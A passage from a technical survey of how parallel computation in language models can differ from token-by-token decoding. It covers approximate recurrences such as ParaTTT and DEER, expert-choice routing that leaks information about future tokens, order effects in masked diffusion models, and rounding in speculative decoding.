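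All of these tests are teacher-forced, so they don't measure how much worse the model's own writing becomes. They also cover few documents. Eight documents of 32K tokens contain about 260,000 positions, but positions in the same document share a subject and a style, so the figures are less certain than they would be with 260,000 independent positions. Loo and colleagues trained each version with only one random seed, so some differences between versions could be due to chance.

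### Why the approximation predicts better

The two-round prefill had lower perplexity than the exact recurrence for every model and length in these tests, even though it only approximates that recurrence. During training, the rest of the network received only the output of two rounds of refinement, and its weights adapted to that output. The exact recurrence produces slightly different output.

If this explanation is right, a model should do best with the number of rounds it trained with, and both sizes of model largely do. The 340-million-parameter model that trained with two rounds has its lowest perplexity on encyclopedia text at two rounds, and a version that trained with five has its lowest at five. The 1.3-billion-parameter model, which also trained with two, gets steadily worse on all three tests below as the number of rounds rises beyond two:

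| Rounds in prefill | Perplexity, encyclopedia text | Perplexity, final words of passages | Accuracy, finding facts in web pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.36 | 8.94 | 62.4% |
| 2 | 15.21 | 9.00 | 62.8% |
| 5 | 15.49 | 9.91 | 53.6% |
| 10 | 15.70 | 10.38 | 44.4% |

In the test shown in the last column, the model prefills a web page and then writes a short answer with the exact recurrence. Using ten rounds brings the prefill closer to that recurrence, but accuracy falls by 18 points. Apparently, using the computation the model was trained with matters more here than using the same computation for the prefill and the answer. Raising the number of rounds after training is therefore a poor remedy, even though it improves top-1 agreement.

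ParaTTT's advantage over Gated DeltaNet could shrink or disappear when it generates text. Its perplexity of 15.21 on encyclopedia text, measured with a two-round prefill, is 3.6% below the 15.78 of a Gated DeltaNet model of the same size. But ParaTTT generates text with the exact recurrence, which raised its perplexity by 5.1% on the 4K documents. This comparison is rough because the two percentages come from different texts, and the encyclopedia perplexity is per word, not per token.

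### Training with a varying number of rounds

A better remedy is to keep the model from depending on one particular approximation. Loo and colleagues trained two more versions of the larger model. One switched to five rounds for the last 11 billion of its 100 billion training tokens, which lengthened training by about 7%. In the other, each layer used a random number of rounds between one and five, averaging about 2.3, which lengthened training by about 5%.

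| Rounds in training | Perplexity cost, whole 4K document | Perplexity cost, 16K prefill then 16K decode | Agreement at 4K (2 rounds) | Agreement at 32K (2 rounds) | Agreement at 32K (10 rounds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 2 | 5.1% | 10.4% | 89.5% | 86.8% | 92.3% |
| 2, then 5 | 1.9% | 3.8% | 90.7% | 88.5% | 91.2% |
| Random | 1.1% | 1.7% | 94.5% | 88.1% | 89.2% |

Random rounds reduced the increase in perplexity to 1.1% and 1.7%. Agreement also improved on 4K documents but barely changed on 32K documents, where the two computations still gave different top tokens at 11.9% of positions, compared with 13.2% before.

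These two measures can come apart because gains at some positions and losses at others cancel out in perplexity. Random training seems to have made the model about equally good under both computations without making the computations alike. For someone who wants good text, that may be enough. It isn't enough for someone who wants to reproduce in parallel what the model would have chosen token by token. (The two 32K tests also differ slightly. The perplexity test uses the exact recurrence only for the second half of the document, and the agreement test uses it throughout.)

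Decoding with the approximation itself would, in principle, also remove the structural mismatch. In each round, the gradient for a token depends only on earlier tokens, so a program could carry every round's memory forward one token at a time. With two rounds and the final pass, this would need five 128 by 128 matrices per head instead of two, and correspondingly more work per token. Decoding with the exact recurrence needs less memory and computation, and it is about as fast as decoding Gated DeltaNet.

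### Solving for all states at once: DEER and ParaRNN

Other researchers also compute nonlinear recurrences by repeated guessing, but use Newton's method, which usually needs few rounds once the guess is close. *Parallelizing non-linear sequential models over the sequence length* (2023) introduced this approach under the name DEER. Suppose a layer computes each state from the previous one and the current input, hₜ = F(hₜ₋₁, xₜ), and let gₜ be the current guess at the state after token t. Newton's method replaces F with a straight-line approximation around the guess:

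hₜ = F(gₜ₋₁, xₜ) + Jₜ(hₜ₋₁ − gₜ₋₁)

The Jacobian Jₜ contains the derivatives of the new state with respect to the previous one. The guess is fixed within a round, so the recurrence is linear. A parallel scan can solve it by combining neighbouring steps in pairs, then pairs of pairs, which covers 4,096 tokens in about 12 stages. The solution becomes the next guess. If F is itself linear, a single round gives the exact answer.

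*Towards Scalable and Stable Parallelization of Nonlinear RNNs* (2024) proves that DEER always reaches the right answer in exact arithmetic. As with ParaTTT, however, this is generally guaranteed only after one round per token, which is too slow to be useful. In *ParaRNN*, Danieli, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025) found that three rounds were enough for the two designs they tested, which are adapted from two classic recurrent networks, the GRU and the LSTM. They trained both with about 7 billion parameters and reached perplexities of 9.19 and 9.16, compared with 9.55 for a transformer and 8.62 for Mamba-2. They warn that anyone applying the method to a new design has to check again that a few rounds are enough.

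Whether such a model has a mismatch depends on when the program stops iterating. If the rounds have converged by then, training uses almost the same function as token-by-token decoding, and the two differ only by the solver's remaining error and rounding. ParaTTT stops after two rounds whether or not they have converged.

ParaTTT couldn't easily switch to Newton's method, because the Jacobian has one entry for every pair of numbers in the state. One ParaTTT head has 32,768 numbers in its state, so a full Jacobian would have more than a billion entries for each token. ParaTTT's own guess needs only 128 numbers per token and head. Danieli and colleagues keep the Jacobian small by changing the model so that each unit's state depends on its own past but not on the past of other units in the same layer. Later layers have to mix the information from different units.

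Mishra, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *M²RNN*, object that this restriction gives up much of what makes nonlinear recurrence powerful, and that nobody knows in advance how many rounds a design will need. Their model also processes tokens in sequence during training, so there is no structural mismatch between training and generation. To limit the loss of speed, they suggest using such layers sparingly. Replacing a single recurrent layer in an existing hybrid model had little effect on training speed and improved accuracy about as much as replacing all of them.

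### Which recurrences allow it

The number of rounds depends on what happens to a small disturbance of the state. Gonzalez, Kozachkov and colleagues (2025), in *Predictability Enables Parallelization of Nonlinear State Space Models*, measure this with the largest Lyapunov exponent:

λ = lim (1/T) log‖J_T ⋯ J₂J₁‖, as T grows

A disturbance grows or shrinks roughly like exp(λt) after t steps, where λ is unrelated to ParaTTT's damping. If λ is negative, the disturbance gradually fades, and they call the system predictable. If λ is positive, the disturbance grows exponentially, as in chaotic systems such as the weather.

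They argue that a solver can measure the error in a guess only by checking how well each state follows from the one before. If a guess has a tiny error in the first state and every later state follows correctly from it, the solver measures only that tiny error. The later states are nearly right if the system is predictable, but may be completely wrong if it is chaotic.

Gonzalez and colleagues show that for sufficiently predictable systems, the total time grows with the square of log T, because each round takes about log T stages and the number of rounds also grows with log T. They tested this on nine chaotic systems over 30,000 steps. The Lorenz system, a simplified model of convection with an exponent of 1.02, needed as many rounds as steps. An observer of the same system, a stable process that reconstructs its state from partial measurements, had an exponent of −6.28 and needed three rounds.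 On an H100 chip, the parallel method was about ten times as fast as sequential computation for predictable recurrent networks and about ten times slower for unpredictable ones.

The exponent also matters for rounding. Even a perfect solver rounds differently from a sequential program, and an unpredictable recurrence would amplify the difference. With an exponent of 0.1 per token, a disturbance of 0.004, about the largest rounding error in bf16, would grow to 1 after about 55 tokens. With an exponent of −0.1, it would shrink toward zero. Designing a recurrence to be predictable therefore makes parallel training fast and keeps prefill and decode close together. Measuring the exponent in trained ParaTTT layers could help explain why ten rounds still leave a gap of 5% to 8%.

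*Unifying Optimization and Dynamics to Parallelize Sequential Computation* (2026) also concludes that a predictable model can be thought of as a stack of about log T linear models, because each round is a linear recurrence and such a model needs only about log T rounds.

### Linear attention in disguise?

Liu, Elflein and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention*, go further and argue that many test-time training layers already are a form of linear attention. Their theorem covers networks whose last layer is linear and has no bias term (a constant added to the output). Let φₜ be the part of the network below that layer, after the update for token t. Each gradient step adds to the last layer's weights the product of an error signal gᵢ and the hidden features of the key, so the output is

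oₜ = (W₀ + Σᵢ gᵢ φᵢ₋₁(kᵢ)ᵀ) φₜ(qₜ), for i from 1 to t

This has the same form as linear attention, with gᵢ as the value, φᵢ₋₁(kᵢ) as the key and φₜ(qₜ) as the query. In ordinary linear attention, each key and value is available before the recurrence starts. Here, gᵢ and φᵢ₋₁ depend on all the updates before token i, so a program still has to compute them in sequence or approximate them.

Liu and colleagues obtain an exact parallel form only under two further conditions. The layer may update only its last weight matrix, so that φ stays fixed, and it may not rescale the weights after each update. They tested this on LaCT, a test-time training design that normally works with blocks of thousands of tokens. Updating only the last matrix lowered a language model's perplexity from 16.43 to 15.93. Removing the rescaling as well raised it to 16.31, still slightly better than the original. This also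 allowed a parallel scan, which made the layer 2.7 times as fast as running it sequentially. Reducing the layer to standard linear attention gave a perplexity of 16.80.

They also question whether these layers store and retrieve information as their designers intended. When they retrained the model with the sign of every inner gradient reversed, so that each step made the small network worse at predicting values, perplexity was 16.19, again slightly better than the original. Giving a finished model more gradient steps per update made the small network better at predicting values but the language model worse. They attribute this to a mismatch between training and use. The surrounding network adapts to whatever the inner computation does during training, so switching to a supposedly better version can disrupt the network. The ParaTTT results fit this explanation.

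It's less clear whether ParaTTT could also do without updates to its hidden layer. Its results on odd and even counts suggest that these updates help with tasks that require tracking a changing state, and LaCT's large blocks may keep it from benefiting much from them. Switching the refinement off in a finished ParaTTT model ruins its predictions, but this is a poor test because the model was trained with the refinement on. A fairer test would be to train ParaTTT from the start with a fixed hidden layer. The memory would then be a Gated DeltaNet operating on fixed features, with an exact parallel form and no structural mismatch.

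## Models whose predictions depend on the order by design

ParaTTT's parallel and token-by-token computations differ because the parallel one stops before it reaches the exact answer. In two other designs, the mismatch is structural. Expert-choice routing makes a prediction depend on tokens that haven't been generated yet, because it ranks all the tokens of a text before deciding which of them a part of the network will process. In masked diffusion models, which fill in blanks in any order and often several at a time, a prediction depends on the order in which the tokens are generated.

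### Ranking tokens before processing them

Many large models are mixtures of experts. They replace the part of each layer that processes each position separately with several smaller networks, called experts, each of which processes only some of the tokens. This gives a model more weights without more computation per token. A router scores every token for every expert. The usual method, token-choice routing, sends each token to the one or few experts with the highest scores. The choice depends only on the token's own vector, so it is the same in prefill and decode unless scores are so close that rounding changes which experts rank highest.

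The load can become very uneven, though. Zhou, Lei and colleagues (2022), in *Mixture-of-Experts with Expert Choice Routing*, found that some experts could exceed their capacity by 20% to 40%, in which case the program drops the surplus tokens. They proposed expert-choice routing, in which each expert processes the k tokens with the highest scores for that expert:

k = n × c / e

Here n is the number of tokens in the batch, e the number of experts, and c the average number of experts per token. Every expert processes the same number of tokens, but a token may go to several experts or to none. The new method reached the same perplexity as a token-choice method in less than half the training steps. After fine-tuning on 11 language-understanding tasks, the largest model scored 92.6 on average, compared with 90.3 for token choice. These tasks give the model the text to judge up front, so they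 don't test what happens when it has to write a long text.

### Four tokens and two places

Suppose an expert has room for two tokens in a text of four, and the router gives the tokens scores of 0.6, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9. The table shows which tokens go to the expert as the text grows.

| Tokens so far | Scores so far | Tokens with a place |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.6, 0.3 | 1 and 2 |
| 3 | 0.6, 0.3, 0.5 | 1 and 3 |
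| 4 | 0.6, 0.3, 0.5, 0.9 | 1 and 4 |

Prefill has all four scores, so the expert processes only tokens 1 and 4. If decode applies the same rule to the tokens it has so far, each token is selected when it arrives, and the expert processes all four. Token 4 then displaces token 3, but by that time the model has already used the expert's output for token 3 to predict token 4 and to compute keys and values that it cached in later layers. Decode can't avoid this by reserving places for later tokens, because their scores aren't available yet.

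The proof that prefill and decode agree in exact arithmetic requires everything outside attention to work on each position separately. Expert-choice routing does not, because each expert ranks the tokens against one another. The causal mask still gives token 4 zero weight in token 3's attention sum, but token 4 affects token 3 through the ranking.

### A substitute for the ranking

Raposo, Ritter and colleagues (2024), in *Mixture-of-Depths*, used the same kind of ranking to save computation. In every second block of their best models, only the 256 highest-scoring tokens out of 2,048 go through attention and the network that follows it. The other 87.5% skip the block:

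new vector = x + r · f(x) for the selected tokens, and x for the rest

Here r is the router's score and f is the block's computation, in which the selected tokens attend only to one another. Some versions matched ordinary transformers trained with the same total computation while taking over 60% more training steps per second.

To generate text with these models, Raposo and colleagues needed a rule for selecting tokens that doesn't use later tokens' scores, and they tested two. The first adds a term to the training objective that pushes the router's output above 0.5 for selected tokens and below 0.5 for the others. During generation, a token is then selected if its output is above 0.5. The added term made the main training objective 0.2% to 0.3% worse. The second rule uses a small separate network, trained to predict from a token's own vector whether that token will be among the 256 selected.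 This network has no effect on the rest of the model.

Raposo and colleagues say that this prediction task quickly reaches 99% accuracy, though a figure caption gives upwards of 97%. A program that always predicted "skip" would already be right 87.5% of the time, because only 256 tokens in a text of 2,048 should be selected. For a text of that length, 99% accuracy means about 20 wrong decisions per block, and 97% means about 61. If a model has 12 such blocks, each with 99% accuracy and independent errors, only about 89% of tokens would take the right path through all of them.

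These errors seem to do little harm. Raposo and colleagues saw little loss of performance when they replaced the ranking with the predictor on 256,000 held-out sequences (500 million tokens). But they didn't report how often the top token changed, and as with ParaTTT, the top token can change fairly often even when perplexity barely changes.

*Mixture-of-Recursions* (2025), which varies how many times each token goes through a shared set of layers, also trains an auxiliary router to predict the ranking during generation.

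### How much of the future leaks

Ranking can also distort training, because a token's route contains information about later tokens. In the example, token 3 has the second-highest score of the first three, so if it doesn't get a place, a later token must have scored higher. A network could learn to use this information to predict the next token, which would lower its training loss in a way that decode can't reproduce.

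Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts*, calculated how much information the routes could carry. If each token goes to K of N experts on average, and R = K/N, the capacity of one layer is more than

K · log₂((1 − R)/R) bits per token

For two experts out of 16, this is 5.6 bits per layer, or about 50 bits over nine layers. Identifying one token in a vocabulary of 32,000 takes only 15 bits.

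That figure is too high for a real computer. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Threshold Routing for Autoregressive Language Modeling*, point out that an expert's selection of tokens is equivalent to a cutoff, the lowest score selected. If the cutoff were known in advance, each token's route would depend only on its own score. All the information about the future is therefore in the cutoffs, and a computer stores each one in 16 or 32 bits. The nine-layer example has 144 cutoffs, which hold 2,304 bits at 16 bits each. That is at most 4.5 bits per token when 512 tokens are ranked together, and 0.28 when 8,192 are. Sun and colleagues also prove that the higher figure is attainable with unlimited precision, so in this case rounding reduces the problem.

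Wang and colleagues found evidence that models exploit the leak. They trained a model with 2 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens and varied the number of tokens that each expert ranked together. Groups of 512 tokens produced an abnormal drop in loss of about 10% compared with groups of 2,048 or 8,192, even though a smaller group gives an expert less choice and should make predictions slightly worse. The drop disappeared when the researchers shuffled the tokens before forming the groups. Shuffling is a good control because it separates most tokens from their neighbours without changing the group size. The size of the drop is also plausible. Another model in the study has a perplexity of 9.5, or about 3.2 bits per token, and 10% of that is only 0.3 bits.

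### Routing that uses only the past

Sun and colleagues replace the ranking with a fixed threshold for each expert. During training, the program keeps a moving average of the expert's past cutoffs:

new threshold = 0.999 × old threshold + 0.001 × cutoff in the current batch

The expert processes every token that scores above its threshold. If the threshold in the four-token example were 0.55, the expert would process tokens 1 and 4 whatever came after them. The routing is therefore the same in prefill and decode. The drawback is that an expert's load varies from batch to batch.

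They also tested whether a model trained with the ranking could switch to thresholds without retraining. The table gives results for models with 575 million parameters.

| Tokens ranked together in training | Training loss, with ranking | Validation loss, with thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 2.874 | 2.910 |
| 8,000 | 2.844 | 2.845 |
| 64,000 | 2.836 | 2.841 |
| 512,000 | 2.840 | 2.843 |

With the smallest group, the gap of 0.036 corresponds to a 3.7% increase in perplexity. With larger groups, the gap almost disappears because the cutoff hardly varies from one batch to the next. The two losses come from different texts, so gaps of a few thousandths mean little. There is no sign here of the leak that Wang and colleagues found, but they saw it only with groups of 512 tokens.

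A larger model, with 2.4 billion parameters, reached a validation loss of 2.620 when trained with thresholds, 2.621 with ranking and 2.687 with token choice. Expert choice's advantage over token choice therefore doesn't seem to depend on seeing future tokens. The comparison is small by current standards, with 11.2 billion training tokens and only one version of token choice at this size. Training and use also still differ slightly, because the program keeps each expert's load between half and one and a half times the target only during training. Sun and colleagues used ordinary expert choice for the first 4,000 training steps and report that the limit rarely took effect after that.

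Other replacements keep some form of competition between tokens. *Route Experts by Sequence, not by Token* (2025) gives each text a total number of expert uses to divide among its tokens, with an online version for generation. On school mathematics problems, the number of experts per token rose over the course of an answer, so the model had apparently learned to leave some uses for later tokens, even though early tokens do not yet have to compete with them. Accuracy rose from 60.5% to 63.7% on answers shorter than 50 tokens but was unchanged at 25% on those of 150 to 250 tokens.

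Another approach ranks the current tokens of different texts against one another, so that no expert's selection depends on later tokens. But a user's output then depends on what other users send, even in exact arithmetic. Sun and colleagues note that this also raises privacy concerns.

Many developers stay with token choice, and *Slicing and Dicing* (2026) cites the leak as one of its reasons for doing so. Wang and colleagues even out the load by adding a bias to each expert's scores and adjusting it after every batch according to that batch's load. In a model with 3 billion parameters, this reduced the busiest expert's excess over the average load from 52% to 4%, and perplexity fell from 7.97 to 7.92. *Improving MoE Compute Efficiency by Composing Weight and Data Sparsity* (2026) tries to vary the computation per token within token choice. According to Sun and colleagues, it builds on experts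 that do no computation, so a token can skip work by going to one of them.

Expert choice is less of a problem in a model that always has a complete sequence to rank. *Expert-Choice Routing Enables Adaptive Computation in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies it to diffusion models, whose sequence includes a blank for every token not yet generated.

### Filling in blanks

A masked diffusion model starts with a prompt followed by blanks. Its network attends in both directions and predicts a token for every blank at once. The program keeps the most confident predictions, turns the rest back into blanks and runs the network again. Developers train the network by hiding a random share of the tokens in a text and having it predict them from the rest, so the model can fill in blanks in any order. It can save time by filling in several per step.

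Filling in several at once causes errors even if the network's predictions are perfect. Suppose a sentence has two blanks for the name of a city, which is New York or Los Angeles with probability one half each. The correct prediction for the first blank is "New" or "Los" with equal probability, and for the second it is "York" or "Angeles" with equal probability. A program that draws the two words independently gets these results:

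| Name | Correct probability | Independent draws |
|---|---|---|
| New York | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Los Angeles | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| New Angeles | 0 | 1/4 |
| Los York | 0 | 1/4 |

Half of the names are mixed when the program fills in both blanks at once. None are mixed if it fills in one blank and runs the network again before filling in the other, because once "New" is in place, the network gives "York" a probability of one. The program can also start with the second word, since "York" makes "New" certain.

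Greedy decoding doesn't solve the problem and can make it worse. Suppose the probabilities are 0.4 for Los Angeles, 0.3 for New York and 0.3 for New Orleans. The most likely first word is "New", at 0.6, and the most likely second word is "Angeles", at 0.4. A greedy decoder that fills in both words at once would write "New Angeles" every time.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) analyse this error in general in *Generation Order and Parallel Decoding in Masked Diffusion Models*. With a perfect model, filling in one token at a time gives the correct distribution in any order, but filling in several at once does so only if those tokens are independent given the tokens already in place.

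They also show that the size of the error depends heavily on how one measures it. Let p be the correct distribution and q the one that parallel sampling produces. KL(p‖q), which they call forward KL, measures how strongly the tokens depend on one another. In the two-city example it is ln 2, or 0.69. Reverse KL, KL(q‖p), is infinite, because the program produces names that should never occur. Suppose instead that each mixed name is very unlikely but possible. The forward figure hardly notices how unlikely it is, while the reverse figure keeps growing:

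| Correct probability of each mixed name | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.68 | 2.4 |
| 0.000001 | 0.69 | 5.9 |

Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend measuring reverse KL and the share of outputs that are nearly impossible under the correct distribution. In their experiments on an artificial language whose correct probabilities they knew, parallel sampling could score badly on both measures even when forward KL was modest.

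Checking each result and discarding the mixed names takes two attempts on average for one name, but about 1,000 for ten unrelated names that all have to be right at once. In general, the expected computation needed to remove the error completely grows exponentially with forward KL. Turning doubtful tokens back into blanks takes much less computation, but it doesn't guarantee the correct distribution.

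### How strongly neighbouring tokens depend on each other

In *Line-Coupled Language Model*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured this dependence in real text. They hid four tokens from iLLaDA-8B-Instruct, a masked diffusion model, and recorded its loss on one of them, first with all four hidden and then with the other three revealed. If the tokens were independent, revealing the other three would not change the loss on average.

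| Text | Drop in loss, four consecutive tokens | Drop in loss, one token from each of four lines |
|---|---|---|
| Prose | 2.64 | 0.07 |
| Code | 1.00 | 0.14 |

In groups of four consecutive tokens of prose, knowing the other three made the correct token about 14 times as likely (geometric mean). When the four tokens were on different lines, the increase was only about 7%. Parallel sampling should therefore do much less damage if the tokens the program chooses at the same time are spread across the text.

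Li and colleagues built a model around this result. It writes several lines at once, adding one token to each active line per step. It isn't a diffusion model, and it uses an ordinary causal mask over the tokens in the order it writes them. Training uses the same order, so the parallel and step-by-step computations are the same function in exact arithmetic. With 881 million parameters, the model wrote 2.94 tokens per step. Its perplexity was 11.52, compared with 10.95 for an ordinary transformer trained on the same amount of text. That 5% increase includes the effect of choosing several tokens at once, because the model makes the same simultaneous predictions when it is scored.

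### One text, several probabilities

Filling in one blank at a time avoids the mixed names, but a trained masked diffusion model still gives different results in different orders. According to the chain rule of probability, the order shouldn't matter:

p(New York) = p(New) · p(York | New) = p(York) · p(New | York)

Nothing in the network ensures that a text gets the same probability whatever order its words are predicted in. If the network predicts "New York" from left to right, it might give "New" a probability of 0.5 and then "York" 0.9, which makes 0.45 for the whole name. If it predicts "York" first, it might give "York" 0.6 and then "New" 0.9, which makes 0.54. A single distribution can't give the same name both probabilities.

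Yao (2026), in *Decoding in Order-Agnostic Language Models*, tested this on LLaDA-2.1-mini, which writes text in blocks of 32 tokens. It writes the blocks from left to right but can fill in the tokens within a block in any order. Yao gave the model the first 32 tokens of each of 1,000 web texts and had it score the next 128 one at a time, varying only the order within each block. The average log-probability per token was −3.00 from left to right and −3.49 when the program always revealed the token to which the model gave the lowest probability.

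This difference of 0.49 is far too large to come from rounding. It raises perplexity from about 20 to 33, and over 128 tokens it changes the probability of the text by a factor of about 10²⁷. The worse result comes from a deliberately bad order that requires knowing the text in advance, so a typical user would see a smaller effect. When the model wrote its own text, choosing the most confident token first was close to writing from left to right. The two methods' texts had almost the same perplexity under another model, GPT-2 Large (7.53 and 7.56), while text written in a random order had a perplexity of 11.65.

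A text's total probability also doesn't determine whether greedy decoding would produce it. Two tokens with probabilities of 0.6 each have a combined probability of 0.36, as do two with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4. Greedy decoding is certain to choose both tokens in the first case, because no other token can have a probability above 0.4. In the second case, another token could have a probability of 0.5 and be chosen instead of the second token. Yao proves, under some simplifying assumptions, that greedy decoding is most likely to reproduce a text of a given total probability when that probability is spread evenly over the steps.

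### Reading order in theory and in trained models

An ordinary left-to-right model can't contradict itself in this way, because it only ever predicts in one order. But one can still train separate models to read the same texts in different orders and compare them. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Probability Consistency in Large Language Models*, prove that their perplexities should be equal if each has learned the true distribution. In any order σ, each prediction is a ratio of two joint probabilities:

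p(x_σ(i) | earlier tokens) = p(first i tokens in order σ) / p(first i − 1 tokens in order σ)

When these ratios are multiplied together, everything cancels except the probability of the whole text, which doesn't depend on the order.

Luo and colleagues then trained 27 GPT-2 models on 1.3 billion tokens of neuroscience papers. The models had 124, 355 or 774 million parameters and read the text forwards, backwards or in a shuffled order, with three random initialisations for each combination. They criticise earlier comparisons for leaving out the start-of-text marker or retraining the tokenizer on reversed text, which meant the models weren't scoring the same sequences. Their own models all used the same tokenizer and start-of-text marker.

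On 9,413 validation texts, the perplexities of forward and backward models had a correlation above 0.99, but the forward models consistently did slightly better. This advantage grew with model size, from 0.19 standard deviations of the difference between texts for the smallest models to 0.67 for the largest. Models that read shuffled text trailed the forward models by 2.1 to 2.4 standard deviations.

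Luo and colleagues trace the differences to attention, which favours certain positions, such as nearby ones. Shuffling breaks up the local patterns that such a network learns easily. Their results concern separate models that have learned different distributions. Yao found a stronger kind of inconsistency, because a single set of weights gives conflicting probabilities.

Zhang and colleagues argue that order matters in an imperfect model because an early mistake changes the context for everything that follows, so it can do more damage than a late one. This favours filling in the easiest tokens first. They assume that the model makes larger errors where the next token is more uncertain, and they minimise an upper limit on the total error rather than the error itself. Their argument therefore supports the practice but does not prove that it is best.

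The order can also determine whether a model reasons before it answers. Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Out of Order*, asked models to write the answer first and the reasoning after it. Qwen2.5-7B, which writes from left to right, lost up to 67% of the accuracy it had when the reasoning came first. LLaDA-8B, a masked diffusion model, lost at most 14%, because it could leave the answer blank while it filled in the reasoning. The table shows the average step, out of 256, at which LLaDA had filled in the answer to problems of increasing difficulty.

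| Calculation | Forced left to right | Most confident tokens first |
|---|---|---|
| X + Y + Z | 10.0 | 10.1 |
| X + Y − Z | 10.1 | 12.8 |
| (X + Y) × Z | 11.9 | 63.1 |
| (X − Y × Z) × W | 13.4 | 203.1 |

Waiting didn't always help, however. LLaDA took longest over the hardest calculation and still got only one answer right.

### Why cached values go stale

A causal transformer's cached keys and values stay valid as the text grows, but Li and colleagues note that those in a diffusion model can become outdated. Suppose the text is "[blank] York". In the first layer, the key for "York" depends only on the word and its position. Attention then mixes information from the blank into the vector for "York", so its key in the second layer becomes outdated when the program fills in "New". The cached key at the position of "New" is outdated from the first layer on, because it was computed from the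 blank.

A program can recompute everything at each step, which is exact but slow, or reuse old keys and values and accept an approximation. Writing in blocks can make exact reuse possible. In LLaDA-2.1, tokens attend only to their own block and earlier blocks, so a finished block's keys and values don't change when the model writes later ones. The program can therefore cache them exactly, provided it recomputes the block once after filling in its last blank.

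Attention in both directions also makes it harder to score a finished text. An ordinary transformer computes the probability of every token in one prefill. If a masked diffusion model were given the whole text, its input would contain the tokens it was supposed to predict, so the program has to put the blanks back and repeat the steps that generated the text. For 128 tokens written one at a time, that means 128 different inputs, which can run in parallel because the text is already known. The program also needs a record of the order in which the model filled in the blanks, because a different order would give different probabilities for the same text.

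## Speculative decoding, which checks drafted tokens in one parallel pass

To produce several tokens per step, speculative decoding has a small model draft a few tokens and the main model score them all in one parallel pass to decide which to keep. A diffusion model that fills in several blanks at once lacks this check, so it can write "New Angeles". In exact arithmetic, speculative decoding produces text that follows the main model's distribution. In bf16, however, two of the three studies below found that more than half of greedy texts changed, because a model rounds differently when it scores several tokens at once.

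### Drafting and checking

Memory traffic limits decoding speed, so scoring several tokens in one pass takes hardly longer than scoring one. *SpecPilot* (Li, Chai et al., 2026) reports that the matrix multiplications in Qwen3.8-27B took 17.9 milliseconds for one token and 18.6 for 64.

Suppose the draft model proposes four tokens. The main model processes the last token of the existing text and these four in a single pass, using its cache for everything earlier. This gives five sets of probabilities, one for each drafted position and one for the position after them. The program then checks the drafts from left to right. It replaces the first one that fails and discards those after it, because the draft model chose them to follow the rejected token. If all four pass, the program takes a fifth token from the last set of probabilities. Each pass therefore adds between one and five tokens.

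Under greedy decoding, a draft passes if it is the main model's top token. For random sampling, Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2022), in *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding*, gave a rule that compares the two models' probabilities. Let q(x) be the draft model's probability for token x and p(x) the main model's. The program keeps a drafted token x with probability

min(1, p(x) / q(x))

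If it rejects x, it draws a replacement from the distribution

r(x) = max(0, p(x) − q(x)) / Σᵤ max(0, p(u) − q(u))

The program rejects some of the tokens that the draft model proposes too often and replaces them with tokens that it proposes too rarely. The chance of keeping a drafted token is one minus the total-variation distance between p and q. If that chance is 80% at every position, drafting four tokens yields 1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + 0.8⁴ = 3.36 tokens per pass on average.

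Chen, Borgeaud and colleagues (2023) independently arrived at the same rule in *Accelerating Large Language Model Decoding with Speculative Sampling*. They used a model with 4 billion parameters to draft tokens for Chinchilla, which has 70 billion, and generated text 1.9 to 2.5 times as fast as with Chinchilla alone.

### Why the output follows the main model

Suppose there are only two tokens, A and B. The main model gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, but the draft model gives them 0.8 and 0.2.

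| Draft | Draft model's probability | Chance of keeping it | Drafted and kept | Drafted and rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0 |

B always replaces a rejected A, because B is the only token that the draft model proposes less often than the main model would. The program therefore writes A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4, which are the main model's own probabilities.

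The same argument works for any vocabulary. The chance that the program drafts x and keeps it is q(x) · min(1, p(x)/q(x)), which equals min(p(x), q(x)). The chance that it rejects a draft, whichever token that was, is 1 − Σᵤ min(p(u), q(u)). This equals Σᵤ max(0, p(u) − q(u)), the denominator in the formula for r, so the two cancel and replacements add max(0, p(x) − q(x)) to the probability of x. The total is

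min(p(x), q(x)) + max(0, p(x) − q(x)) = p(x)

A poor draft model makes the method slower but doesn't change the distribution. The same argument applies at each position in turn, so it holds for whole texts.

The proof tacitly assumes that the main model would compute the same distribution p in a single-token pass as in the block pass, where it scores several tokens together. The p in the proof comes from the block pass, so without this assumption the proof does not show that the text follows the distribution of ordinary decoding. For a causal transformer in exact arithmetic, the assumption follows from the same induction that shows prefill and decode to be equal. It would fail for a model with expert-choice routing, because the drafted tokens would compete with one another for the limited places in each expert.

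In bf16, the single-token pass and the block pass round differently. If the single-token pass gives A a probability of 0.600 and the block pass gives it 0.598, sampling produces A 59.8% of the time instead of 60%, which hardly matters. Under greedy decoding, however, a shift of that size can change the token if the top two are almost tied. The draft model can then influence the text, because the number of drafted tokens determines the shape of the block, which affects the rounding.

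In the model that Li and colleagues timed, 48 of the 64 layers are Gated DeltaNet, so a program that rejects a draft must also restore a saved copy of the recurrent state. If it restored the wrong copy, the resulting mismatch would be structural.

### How often greedy text changes

Leviathan and colleagues reported "identical outputs". Chen and colleagues claimed only that the distribution was the same "within hardware numerics", and warned that if rounding changed one token, two greedy texts could become very different from there on. vLLM's developers make the same reservation in their documentation page *Speculative Decoding*, although nearly all their end-to-end tests require greedy text to match with and without drafts.

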